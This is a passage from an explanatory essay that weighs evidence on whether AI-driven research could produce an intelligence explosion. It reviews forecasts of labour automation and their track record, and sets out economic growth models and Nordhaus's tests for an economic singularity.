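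In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam accepted that AI helps to improve AI but denied that this would lead to an explosion. Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement would lead to only 0.1 to 0.2 further ones. A single advance would then yield a total of 1.11 to 1.25 advances, including the first, before the process died out.

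Naam noted that agents in OpenAI's data completed only short pieces of research. He argued that better AI brings diminishing returns, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. He conceded that he could be wrong, since forecasters have often underestimated AI.

METR's assessment, published six weeks later, contradicts the last of these points. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the disagreement partly to the data each side had. He writes that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but that the acceleration is clear when the data include models that Anthropic uses internally. Even some people who expected AI to speed up research were surprised,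 including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR itself was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It said it was plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

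None of this refutes Naam's main claim. A company can double its pace once by handing routine work to agents, and then stay at the new pace because the remaining work is harder to automate. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Smith summarises, agree that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress requires more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The loop can sustain itself only if the returns to research are high enough, and published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Naam's claim that the loop is five to ten times too weak is more pessimistic than most of these estimates.

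Smith has come to doubt that the argument deserves so much attention. He points out that AI already surpasses people in many respects, and he expects it to surpass them in most or all respects soon, whether or not there is an intelligence explosion.

### What would show the loop closing

In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish an AI system from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes changes to the system, tests them and decides which to keep. Self-improvement is recursive only when the improver gets better too. People could run the same improver for years and produce a better agent every time, so better agents alone do not show that self-improvement is becoming recursive.

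Researchers could test this by giving successive models the same starting system, computing power and time, with no human help. If later models produced larger improvements, they would be getting better at improving AI systems. Anthropic's exercise with the training program already works this way, and the rise from 3 to 52 times is large, but the exercise covers only a small part of AI research. Epoch plans to repeat its test of invention, which covers much more. If an agent matched the human method without having seen it, that would be strong evidence that AI can also do the creative part of the research.

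However, starting from the same system every time leaves out the growing difficulty of research. A test of whether the loop sustains itself would have each model improve the latest system instead. Suppose a model makes its successor 20 per cent more efficient in a month, the successor achieves the same gain in three weeks, and the next model does so in two. If this continued for many rounds on the same computers, without people choosing the experiments, the loop would be sustaining itself. If the gains were 20, 8 and 3 per cent in rounds of equal length, the loop would be dying out, even though AI was doing all the work.

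No company is likely to stop buying computers for such a test, so outsiders will probably have to rely on less direct signs. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. OpenAI used this list to classify its agents' work and found that high-level planning made up very little of it. If agents took over that planning, and progress kept accelerating although staff and computing power grew no faster than before, Naam's position would become hard to defend. His opponents would have to explain the result if agents took over the planning and progress did not speed up.

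## How forecasts of labour automation are made and how they have fared

AI research is only one occupation, and a forecast of labour automation has to cover them all. Most forecasters start from a list of what workers do. The usual source is O*NET, a US government database that describes about a thousand occupations and the tasks in each. The forecaster then works through five steps:

1. Split each occupation into tasks.
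2. Score each task for whether the technology could do it or greatly speed it up.
3. Combine the task scores into a score for the occupation.
4. Weight the occupations by how many people work in them, or by their total wages.
5. Lower the result to allow for work that people still do more cheaply and for employers who won't adopt the technology in time.

Many well-known forecasts stop after the fourth step.

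In a hypothetical town with 200 bookkeepers, 300 nurses and 500 shop assistants, a forecaster judges that software could do 60 per cent of the bookkeepers' work, 10 per cent of the nurses' and 20 per cent of the shop assistants'. Weighted by employment, that is 25 per cent of the town's work. If software is cheaper than people for only two-fifths of that work, the figure falls to 10 per cent. If half of the employers then adopt the software within ten years, the figure falls to 5 per cent.

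The forecaster could instead count everyone in an occupation where software could do more than half of the work. All 200 bookkeepers, or 20 per cent of jobs, would then count as at risk. With a cut-off of 70 per cent, nobody would. The same scores can therefore produce a headline figure of 25, 20, 5 or 0 per cent.

### Whole occupations or individual workers

The most famous forecast, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), gave each of 702 US occupations a single probability that computers could take it over. With a group of machine-learning researchers, Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict those labels from nine features of each occupation, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion it needs. Occupations that the classifier scored above 70 per cent counted as high risk,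 and these made up about 47 per cent of US employment.

Frey and Osborne thought these jobs might become automatable in "perhaps a decade or two", but did not estimate how many of these jobs employers would actually automate. News reports often presented the figure as a prediction that nearly half of all jobs would disappear.

In 2016, the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98 per cent probability of automation, but in a survey of individual workers, only 24 per cent of these clerks did their jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact. Arntz and colleagues worked out how Frey and Osborne's probabilities varied with the tasks that workers reported, and used this to give each worker a separate probability. With the same 70 per cent cut-off, an average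 of 9 per cent of jobs were at high risk across 21 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The figure for the United States was also 9 per cent, so the choice of countries does not explain the difference from Frey and Osborne's estimate.

Arntz and colleagues built on the earlier probabilities, so they had no new information about what computers could do. Their method moved many workers from the top of the scale towards the middle, which put them below the cut-off. A clerk whose probability falls from 98 to 65 per cent is no longer counted, even though 65 per cent is still a high probability.

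Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has held up worse than their estimate of the total share of jobs at risk. They expected originality and social skill to protect workers, and they found that well-paid and well-educated people were at much lower risk. They put the probability of automation below 5 per cent for mathematicians and application developers, and at 90 per cent for roofers. Since then, AI has helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis and taken over most of the coding at Anthropic, but it has so far posed little threat to roofers' jobs.

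Newer measures largely reverse the order. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven measures and finds that those published since 2020 associate higher exposure with higher pay and more complex work. Physical occupations now score low. The seven measures still differ markedly because the researchers made different assumptions, so a worker's supposed risk can depend on the measure used.

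### What an exposure score means

*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, counted a task as exposed if access to a language model would let a person finish it in half the time or less without loss of quality. It did not assess whether a machine could take over the task. Human reviewers and the model GPT-4 both scored the tasks.

Some tasks pass this test with a language model alone, while others need additional software built around the model. Suppose 2 of a bookkeeper's 10 tasks pass with the model alone and another 4 pass with additional software. The bookkeeper's exposure is 20 per cent if only the first 2 tasks count, 40 per cent if the other 4 count half, and 60 per cent if all 6 count fully. Across the US economy, about 15 per cent of tasks were exposed with a language model alone, and between 47 and 56 per cent with additional software. About 80 per cent of workers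 had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent had at least half.

None of these figures is a prediction of job losses, because under the definition, a person still does the task. If exposed tasks fill half of someone's week and AI halves the time they take, it frees a quarter of the week. The scores also leave out the price of the software, and Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast when firms would adopt it.

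Researchers therefore have to measure adoption separately. For example, *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) calculates exposure from task scores, but uses mentions of generative AI in US job advertisements as a sign that firms have adopted it. This measure is imperfect because a firm can use AI every day without mentioning it in an advertisement.

### From exposed tasks to productivity

The economist Daron Acemoglu used exposure scores to forecast productivity, here meaning how much an economy produces from the same labour and capital. His 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a standard result for technologies that cut costs in a small part of the economy. Productivity rises by the size of that part multiplied by the average saving:

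Productivity gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

Acemoglu took the first factor from Eloundou and colleagues. Weighted by wages, it came to 19.9 per cent. For the second, he used a study of computer vision, which found that automation would pay for only 23 per cent of exposed work, and he assumed that this would hold for AI in general over ten years. Two experiments suggested that AI saves about 27 per cent of the labour cost of a task. Labour makes up just over half of all costs, so the third factor was 14.4 per cent:

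0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Productivity would therefore rise by 0.66 per cent over the whole ten years. Doubling any factor doubles the answer, and modest disagreements about several factors make a large difference, as these examples show:

| Assumption | Exposed | Worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 19.9% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
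| AI is cheap enough for most exposed tasks | 19.9% | 80% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| AI can also help with half of all tasks | 50% | 80% | 14.4% | 5.8% |
| AI also saves twice as much on each task | 50% | 80% | 28.8% | 11.5% |

The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into the same formula and got a median of about 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's figure. The 23 per cent is the easiest factor to challenge, because a firm often has to build and train a vision system for one purpose, whereas a single language model can do thousands of different tasks at little extra cost. The exposed share is also out of date, because the reviewers scored tasks in 2023, before agents could work for hours on their own. Other critics object that the formula leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which could raise output without making any existing task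 cheaper.

Most of the ten years that Acemoglu's forecast covers are still to come, so it is too early to say who was right. Even a correct forecast of productivity would not show what happens to jobs.

### Employment in 2025 and 2026

Studies of the whole US labour market have not found mass displacement. In 2025, researchers from Yale's Budget Lab reported for the think tank Brookings that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had hardly changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. The Budget Lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. The labour market was weak that autumn, and Gould's *A weakening labor market* reports that the economy lost 6,000 jobs in November. But unemployment was only 4.0 per cent, thirteen years after Frey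 and Osborne's paper.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll software company, and found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The paper's August 2026 revision, which covers millions of workers up to June 2026, puts the figure at 19 per cent.

The 19 per cent figure is the employment gap between young workers in exposed occupations and young workers elsewhere, not the share of these jobs that have gone. If both groups had started at 100 and the less exposed group had grown to 110, a gap of 19 per cent would put the exposed group at about 89. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has not adjusted in the same way. The declines are mostly in occupations where people use AI to replace their own work, while employment is flat or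 rising where AI mainly helps people do their work. Both kinds of occupation could have the same exposure score.

Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, or allowed for remote work and rising interest rates. It shrank when they allowed for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. The gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of cause and effect. According to a Brookings review, Iscenko and Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT, and they think higher interest rates fit the timing better.

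*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), a study of firms that adopted AI coding tools, provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. It combines adoption records with purchasing cycles that were already in place, which helps separate the effect of the tools from other differences between the firms. After adopting the tools, firms hired fewer early-career workers, but no more workers left than before. Demand shifted towards people with experience and advanced degrees. AI can make beginners more productive at individual tasks, so a forecaster who knew only which tasks AI speeds up could easily have guessed wrong about whom firms would hire. The study covers only the adopting firms, and the people they turned away may have found technical jobs elsewhere.

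Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for signs that new graduates could not find any work. They used a national survey to compare the summer of 2026 with earlier summers, because unemployment among young graduates always rises when a new class leaves college. The rise in 2026 was no larger than usual, even counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Both this result and the 19 per cent gap could be correct, since a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop is still employed.

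Slower hiring can also reduce employment without any redundancies. A firm that loses 10 per cent of its staff each year to retirement and other employers, and replaces only half of them, shrinks by 5 per cent a year. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes research suggesting that this is happening in US offices. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023 and is now about 1.5 million below its 2005 to 2019 trend, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers who calculated the shortfall warn that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. Its size also depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued.

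Figures on job advertisements and employers' plans are mixed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that US advertisements for entry-level jobs fell 7.5 per cent between May 2025 and May 2026, while those for senior jobs rose 14.7 per cent. But employers surveyed in spring 2026 planned to hire 5.6 per cent more new graduates, after planning a cut the previous autumn.

Together, these studies indicate that AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in some occupations, particularly programming. They do not support the claim that AI has reduced overall employment.

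### Call centres and rising demand

Call centres seem an obvious place to look for job losses, because language models are good at answering customers' questions. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that global call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only eight of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, all eight in the last two years.

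Before ChatGPT's release, call centre employment in middle-income countries rose along with other office work. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing, so a general slump is unlikely to be the cause. Of the workers who move to other jobs, only about a tenth get better-paid ones in technical support, customer success, software or data, and half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

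In the Philippines, however, the industry says it is still growing. According to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), contact centres and related business services added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025. Ayeng's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026) gives the industry association's figure for total employment as 1.68 million, which implies growth of a little under 4 per cent.

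The two figures are compatible. Revelio Labs counts call centres worldwide up to 2026, while the Philippine figure is for 2025 and includes other outsourced office work. The worldwide decline began in rich countries, and some of their work may have moved to the Philippines.

AI might even have helped the work move between countries. Emma Harrington, an economist, suggested to Fortune (2026) that firms can hire across borders more easily when language is less of a barrier. An early AI feature that translated eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent. If Harrington is right, the same technology could reduce employment in one country and raise it in another, so neither country's total would be enough to measure the overall effect. The Straits Times also points out that Philippine firms might have hired more people without AI.

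AI's effect on jobs depends on demand. One study found that AI helped customer support workers resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour. If the number of problems stays the same, a call centre needs 13 per cent fewer people. If lower prices and better service attract 15 per cent more work, it needs the same number of people, and if they attract 30 per cent more, it has to hire. Forecasters can estimate the growth in demand from how customers responded to earlier price cuts, but they have less evidence for services that nobody could sell before AI.

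### Slow adoption and new tasks

Firms have also been slow to adopt AI. About every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have recently used AI to produce goods or services. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7 per cent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 per cent in late 2025. The figure rose to about 18 per cent when the bureau began to ask about use in any part of the business. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3 per cent of businesses said that AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0 per cent said that it had reduced it, and 95.7 per cent reported no change.

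Even if every business that reported a change was an AI user, about three-quarters of users saw no effect on staff numbers. This is good evidence against large job losses up to that winter. It is weaker evidence about hiring, because a manager who replaces a junior worker with a senior one can truthfully report no change. A firm may also take years to reorganise its work after buying the software.

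New kinds of work can make up for some of what machines take over. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimate that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of jobs that had not existed in 1940. A forecaster in 1940 who correctly listed every task that machines would do still could not have counted jobs in new occupations such as web design. Brookings notes that current studies have the same gap, since they cover only occupations that already exist. For example, call centres may come to employ more people to supervise automated systems.

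History is a limited guide to whether this will continue. A new task creates jobs for people only if they do it better or more cheaply than a machine. Earlier machines could do only a narrow range of things, so most new work went to people. If AI learns new tasks as quickly as people do, employers could give the new work to AI from the start.

### Tests on paid work

Researchers have also tested AI systems on work that people do for money, so that they don't have to guess from a task's description whether AI can do it. The results depend heavily on how much of the job the test includes. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cited a test in which AI matched or outperformed up to 47 per cent of professionals on a fixed set of economically valuable tasks. That October, *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tested agents on 240 complete freelance projects in 23 fields that clients had paid for. The agents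 automated less than 3 per cent of the projects.

Whole projects are harder to automate than single tasks, partly because errors accumulate. If a project has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the whole project correctly only 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. A system with a very low score can therefore be close to useful, and its score can rise quickly once errors become rare.

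The 3 per cent figure is out of date because AI has improved a great deal since October 2025. But even the newest models fell short when Hong tested them on work from Epoch AI's staff.

### A fixed level of ability

Most automation forecasts assume a particular level of technology and estimate what employers could do with it. Frey and Osborne considered the computer-controlled equipment of their time and the obstacles that engineers expected to remain. Eloundou and colleagues scored the language models of 2023, and Acemoglu used those scores in a ten-year forecast. Assuming a fixed level of technology makes the calculation manageable, but the forecast becomes out of date when the technology improves faster than its author expected.

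A forecast about jobs can still be right when its author is wrong about the technology. In *The Race against the Robots and the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake*, Naudé (2019) predicted that neither massive job losses nor a singularity was imminent. He argued that machines take over tasks and not necessarily jobs, that AI creates new work, and that firms adopt it slowly. He also thought AI innovation was slowing. He was badly wrong about that, but his other reasons did not depend on AI remaining weak, and seven years later there has still been no mass unemployment.

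The forecasts also leave out any effect of automation on the technology itself. They weight occupations by employment, so if AI researchers are one in every 10,000 workers, automating all of their work adds only 0.01 percentage points to the share of jobs automated. But if automating that work made AI improve much faster, the scores for every other occupation could soon be wrong.

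## Whether automating work adds up to a singularity

To find out whether automation could lead to an explosion, an economist has to model the automation of production and research together. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) treated AI as the latest stage of at least two centuries of automation, and worked out what happens when machines take over production, research or both. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote the 1995 research equation behind recent models of self-improvement. In July 2026 he was helping to lead the Federal Reserve's task force on AI while on leave at Anthropic, according to the Fed's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026).

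### Tasks that cannot easily replace one another

In the model, the economy's output depends on a large number of tasks. People do each task until capital (machines and computers) can do it, and capital does it from then on. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another (the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1). For example, a hospital with a perfect diagnostic program still needs somebody to change the dressings.

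Suppose there are only two tasks, thinking (T) and physical work (P), which are equally important and have an elasticity of 0.5. Output is then:

Y = 2 / (1/T + 1/P)

When T and P are both 1, output is 1. If AI makes thinking infinitely productive, 1/T falls to zero, but output only doubles to 2 because physical work is as scarce as before.

The limit is higher if workers can change jobs. If half of the workers used to do the thinking and that half moves to physical work, P doubles and output reaches 4. The table shows how far output could rise, with the same elasticity, as machines take over more of the tasks.

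| Share of tasks that machines do in unlimited quantities | Output if workers stay where they are | Output if workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

Real machines cost money and do a finite amount of work, so output would stay below these limits. But the last column shows that growth can be fast despite a bottleneck. If output rose a hundredfold in twenty years, it would grow by about 26 per cent a year. After that, growth would stop unless machines learned the remaining tasks.

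In the published version of their paper, Aghion and colleagues argue that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They build on economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often make up a shrinking share of the economy. Their products become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on them, even while buying more.

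The same thing can happen to machines as a whole. Suppose machines do half of the tasks, the elasticity is again 0.5, and machine owners and workers each receive half of all income. If the machines become ten times as productive, the owners' share falls to 9 per cent, because the work that only people can do is now scarce. If the machines then take over 90 per cent of the tasks, the owners' share rises to 89 per cent. Owners therefore gain when machines take over new tasks, but can lose when machines only improve at the tasks they already do.

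One of the paper's simulations combines almost complete automation with ordinary growth. Each year, machines take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do. The economy settles at a growth rate of about 2 per cent, and workers still receive around two-thirds of all income, although they do fewer and fewer tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, this growth requires machines to take over only 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and they would do 63 per cent of all tasks after a century. A forecast of this automation would be correct even though growth did not explode.

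### When machines do all the production or all the research

If machines do every production task, output is simply proportional to the number of machines, and the machines can produce more machines. The growth rate is then:

Growth rate = g + sA − d

Even if machines do every job, growth does not accelerate unless the machines also get better. Suppose one unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year, firms invest 20 per cent of output, and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year. Investment then adds 10 per cent to the stock of machines each year and wear removes 5 per cent, so if the machines never improve, the economy grows by 5 per cent a year for ever.

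If A improves by 2 per cent a year, growth starts at 7 per cent, reaches 17 per cent after 35 years, when A has doubled, and reaches 37 per cent after 70 years. Aghion and colleagues call this a "Type I" explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite on any date. Singular growth is a "Type II" explosion, in which output reaches infinity at a finite date.

Automating research can lead to a Type II explosion. If machines do all the research, the stock of ideas, A, grows according to:

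dA/dt = K × A^φ

K is capital, and φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries make research more productive, and negative if the easy discoveries have run out. Better ideas also raise output, which pays for more machines, so K grows along with A. Substituting A for K gives a growth exponent of 1 + φ, so growth is singular if φ is positive. This is the same threshold as returns to research of 1, provided researchers never duplicate each other's work.

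Machines may not have to do everything. If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, a large enough increase in one kind of work can make up for any shortage of another. The model then has two main equations:

Y = A^σ × K^a × L^(1−a)

dA/dt = K^b × S^λ × A^φ

Here a is the share of production tasks that machines do, and b is their share of research tasks. The exponent σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. L is the number of workers and S the number of human researchers, both fixed, and λ allows for duplicated research. The condition for singular growth follows in three steps:

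1. If firms invest a constant share of output, capital eventually grows in proportion to output. Putting K in place of Y in the first equation makes K proportional to A^(σ/(1−a)).
2. Putting this into the second equation makes dA/dt proportional to A^(φ + bσ/(1−a)).
3. That power is the growth exponent. As long as φ is below 1, it is above 1 when

γ = σ/(1−a) × b/(1−φ) > 1

The first step is a shortcut, because capital can fall behind ideas when growth accelerates. Aghion and colleagues prove without it that growth is singular whenever γ (gamma) is above 1. These examples set σ at 1:

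| Production by machines | Research by machines | φ | γ | Singular growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 2 | Yes |
| 50% | 50% | −2 | 0.33 | No |
| 50% | 100% | −2 | 0.67 | No |
| 80% | 100% | −2 | 1.67 | Yes |

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a φ of roughly −2 for the US economy as a whole, where new ideas have become much harder to find. On that assumption, even if machines did all research, a singularity would also require them to do more than two-thirds of production, so that the extra output from each discovery could fund many more machines to look for the next one.

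The result changes if the elasticity is not 1. Growth does not explode with an elasticity below 1 as long as people still do any essential task. If the elasticity is above 1, accumulating machines can drive output to infinity, even without automating any new task. Aghion and colleagues give this as one reason to think an elasticity below 1 is the natural assumption for research.

With an elasticity below 1, partly automated research can still raise growth. Human researchers concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot do, so each remaining task gets more attention. In the long run:

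Growth in ideas = (growth in researchers + growth in their effectiveness) / (1 − φ)

If φ is −2 and the number of researchers grows by 3 per cent a year, ideas grow by 1 per cent a year. If automation also makes researchers 6 per cent more effective every year, ideas grow by 3 per cent a year. That would be a great economic change, but growth would stay steady at the new rate.

### Nordhaus's tests

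The economist William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, searched economic statistics for signs of a coming explosion in growth. He defined the singularity as the time when the economy grows by more than 20 per cent a year. He argued that the outcome depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, such as labour, energy and raw materials. If it replaces them easily, firms use more and more of the input that is improving fastest. If it doesn't, even very rapid progress in computing eventually stops mattering to the economy, because people still need things, such as food, that computing cannot supply.

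In his main simulation, the number of workers is constant, capital improves by 10 per cent a year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth rises slowly at first and goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this simulation although the rate of innovation never changes. This kind of economic singularity doesn't require machines to design better machines, so it could happen without an intelligence explosion.

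Nordhaus then proposed six tests and applied them to US data up to about 2015:

| What to expect before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and hard to distinguish from it | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
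| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becoming a larger share of all capital | Rising, mainly through software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Rapid productivity growth in other industries that official figures for IT had missed | No broad increase | Negative |

Nordhaus also extrapolated the two positive results. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. At the recent pace, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take twenty years. The share of information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar level. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

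Another test was whether consumers spent a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices were falling fastest, which would shift the economy towards its most rapidly improving industries. Data on 89 kinds of consumption since 1929 showed a slight shift away from those industries, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a strong shift towards them would not produce a singularity by itself, because overall growth could never exceed the growth of the fastest industry.

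Nordhaus published the final version in 2021, before ChatGPT. Productivity has since improved, but not enough to reverse his result. The Federal Reserve chair judged that US productivity growth has been reasonably strong in recent quarters but has not shifted to a lastingly higher rate (EconoTimes, *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs*, 2026). In a March 2026 speech published by the Philadelphia Fed (2026), the speaker expected most of any large effect on productivity to be still to come, and thought it would take years to tell which path the economy was on. Williams (2026), in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, also describes how hard it is to recognise changes in productivity growth as they happen.

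The capital share has kept rising. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of output in non-farm businesses at 53.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. That leaves about 46 per cent for capital and everything else. At Nordhaus's rate of increase, that share would still not reach 80 per cent until the late 2090s. Spending on data centres has probably raised the share of information capital too, but that test is based on the whole existing stock of buildings, machines and software, which changes slowly.

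A rising capital share is ambiguous evidence because it could come from higher profits or house prices, and Nordhaus admits that nobody fully understands the increase. A steady share would not rule out extensive automation either, since workers in the simulation by Aghion and colleagues keep two-thirds of income while machines take over nearly every task.

The tests are better at detecting a gradual economic singularity than a sudden one. Nordhaus expected the statistics to give plenty of warning because, in his model, capital gradually replaces labour throughout the economy. If AI research accelerated inside a few companies first, national statistics might hardly change until the companies put the results to wider use. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum to the post *Are we approaching the singularity*, one writer reasonably counts the tests as evidence against a singularity soon.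 On economic arguments alone, the writer would put the chance of one by 2100 at probably less than half, but allows a meaningful chance that it comes much earlier.

### Two meanings of "economic singularity"

In *The Economic Singularity* (2016), the writer Calum Chace uses Nordhaus's term to mean the point at which most people can no longer get paid work, because machines can do anything they could do for money better or more cheaply. Nordhaus's own use of the term is about how fast output grows.

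Chace's singularity and Nordhaus's could each happen without the other. In Nordhaus's simulation, everyone keeps a job, and wages are growing by 200 per cent a year by year 80. Total income grows even faster, so workers' share of it shrinks towards zero. In the earlier example of machines that do all the production but never improve, nobody needs to hire a person, so Chace's singularity would have arrived. But the economy grows by a steady 5 per cent a year, far below Nordhaus's threshold.

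Wages could also rise for some workers while falling for others. Nordhaus considers an economy in which computers can completely replace unskilled workers but not skilled ones. Unskilled workers' wages fall with the price of computers until those workers give up looking for work, while skilled workers stay fully employed and their wages soar. He compares the unskilled workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once and were in great demand until mechanical calculators arrived. If computers replaced doctors and teachers more easily than manual workers, the outcomes would be reversed.

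Both meanings differ from an intelligence explosion. Chace's singularity is an extreme automation forecast, and it might come true even if people improved AI at an ordinary pace.

### An explosion before most work is automated

The two forecasts also come apart if AI research speeds up before other work changes much. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, describe such a sequence in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They distinguish three stages:

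1. In the intelligence explosion, AI takes over AI research and rapidly improves.
2. In the technological explosion, the resulting systems speed up the rest of science and technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this could bring a century's worth of progress in less than a decade.
3. In the industrial explosion, AI and robots take over physical production and build more factories, power stations and robots.

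Very few people do AI research, so the first stage could finish with hardly any effect on employment. It might even slow automation elsewhere. If a company had enough chips to run a million AI workers and used all those chips for its own research, it would have none left to rent to banks and call centres. Most physical jobs would remain until the third stage, because somebody must first build the robots to do them.

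In the model, AI research could explode even if the wider economy does not. φ may be about −2 in the economy as a whole, which is too low for a feedback loop to sustain itself. But several estimates put the returns to research in AI software slightly above 1, which would make φ slightly above 0, so a loop limited to software could sustain itself.

Aghion and colleagues consider a case in which an AI system improves its own thinking until its intelligence is unlimited, while physical tasks remain essential. The direct effect on output may be modest, just as infinite thinking only doubled output in the two-task example. It is much larger if the system can also discover how to make physical work more productive. In one version of their equations, physical productivity explodes too. They warn that these equations may be wrong, since even a superintelligent researcher might find that good ideas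 were running out.

Automation forecasts therefore depend heavily on how long the second and third stages take. If robots and new factories followed within two or three years, a ten-year forecast of employment based on today's machines would be badly wrong. If experiments, construction and regulation took decades, the same forecast might be fairly accurate, even with machines far more intelligent than any person.

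*Productivity and Employment*, from Money and Banking, describes a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues of forecasts for economic growth in 2030. Disagreement about how a given level of AI capability would affect the economy accounted for roughly 16 per cent of the variation in these forecasts, about 50 times as much as disagreement about how capable AI would be. Most of the variation had other causes, and capabilities could matter much more to forecasts beyond 2030. Still, the finding suggests that knowing when superintelligence would arrive would not settle most arguments about growth in the next few years.

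The opposite case, in which automation spreads widely but AI research does not accelerate explosively, requires no unusual assumptions. Companies could use AI for most office work while each improvement in AI took more effort than the last. Machines might also do nearly all the research but still need people to choose the goals, and the speed of those people's decisions would then limit the speed of research. In either situation, a great many workers could lose their jobs without a singularity.

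### Upchurch's case against the singularity

In *Robots and AI at Work* (2018), Martin Upchurch, a scholar of employment relations, used evidence about work to criticise the singularity forecast. He argued that employers were adopting robots slowly, that productivity was weak despite new technology, and that people can decide how they use machines.

Slow adoption is mainly a reason to doubt rapid automation. Upchurch used the International Federation of Robotics' figures for industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The world average rose from 74 in 2016 to 162 in 2023, or about 12 per cent a year, but that is still fewer than two robots per hundred workers.

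Software spreads more easily than robots, but Upchurch's point about employers still holds. According to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026), economists at a Federal Reserve conference in November described the use of AI as "wide but shallow". Many firms use it, but few have reorganised their work around it. Although adoption has been slow so far, the economists also warned that white-collar workers might experience something like the "China shock", the loss of American manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports.

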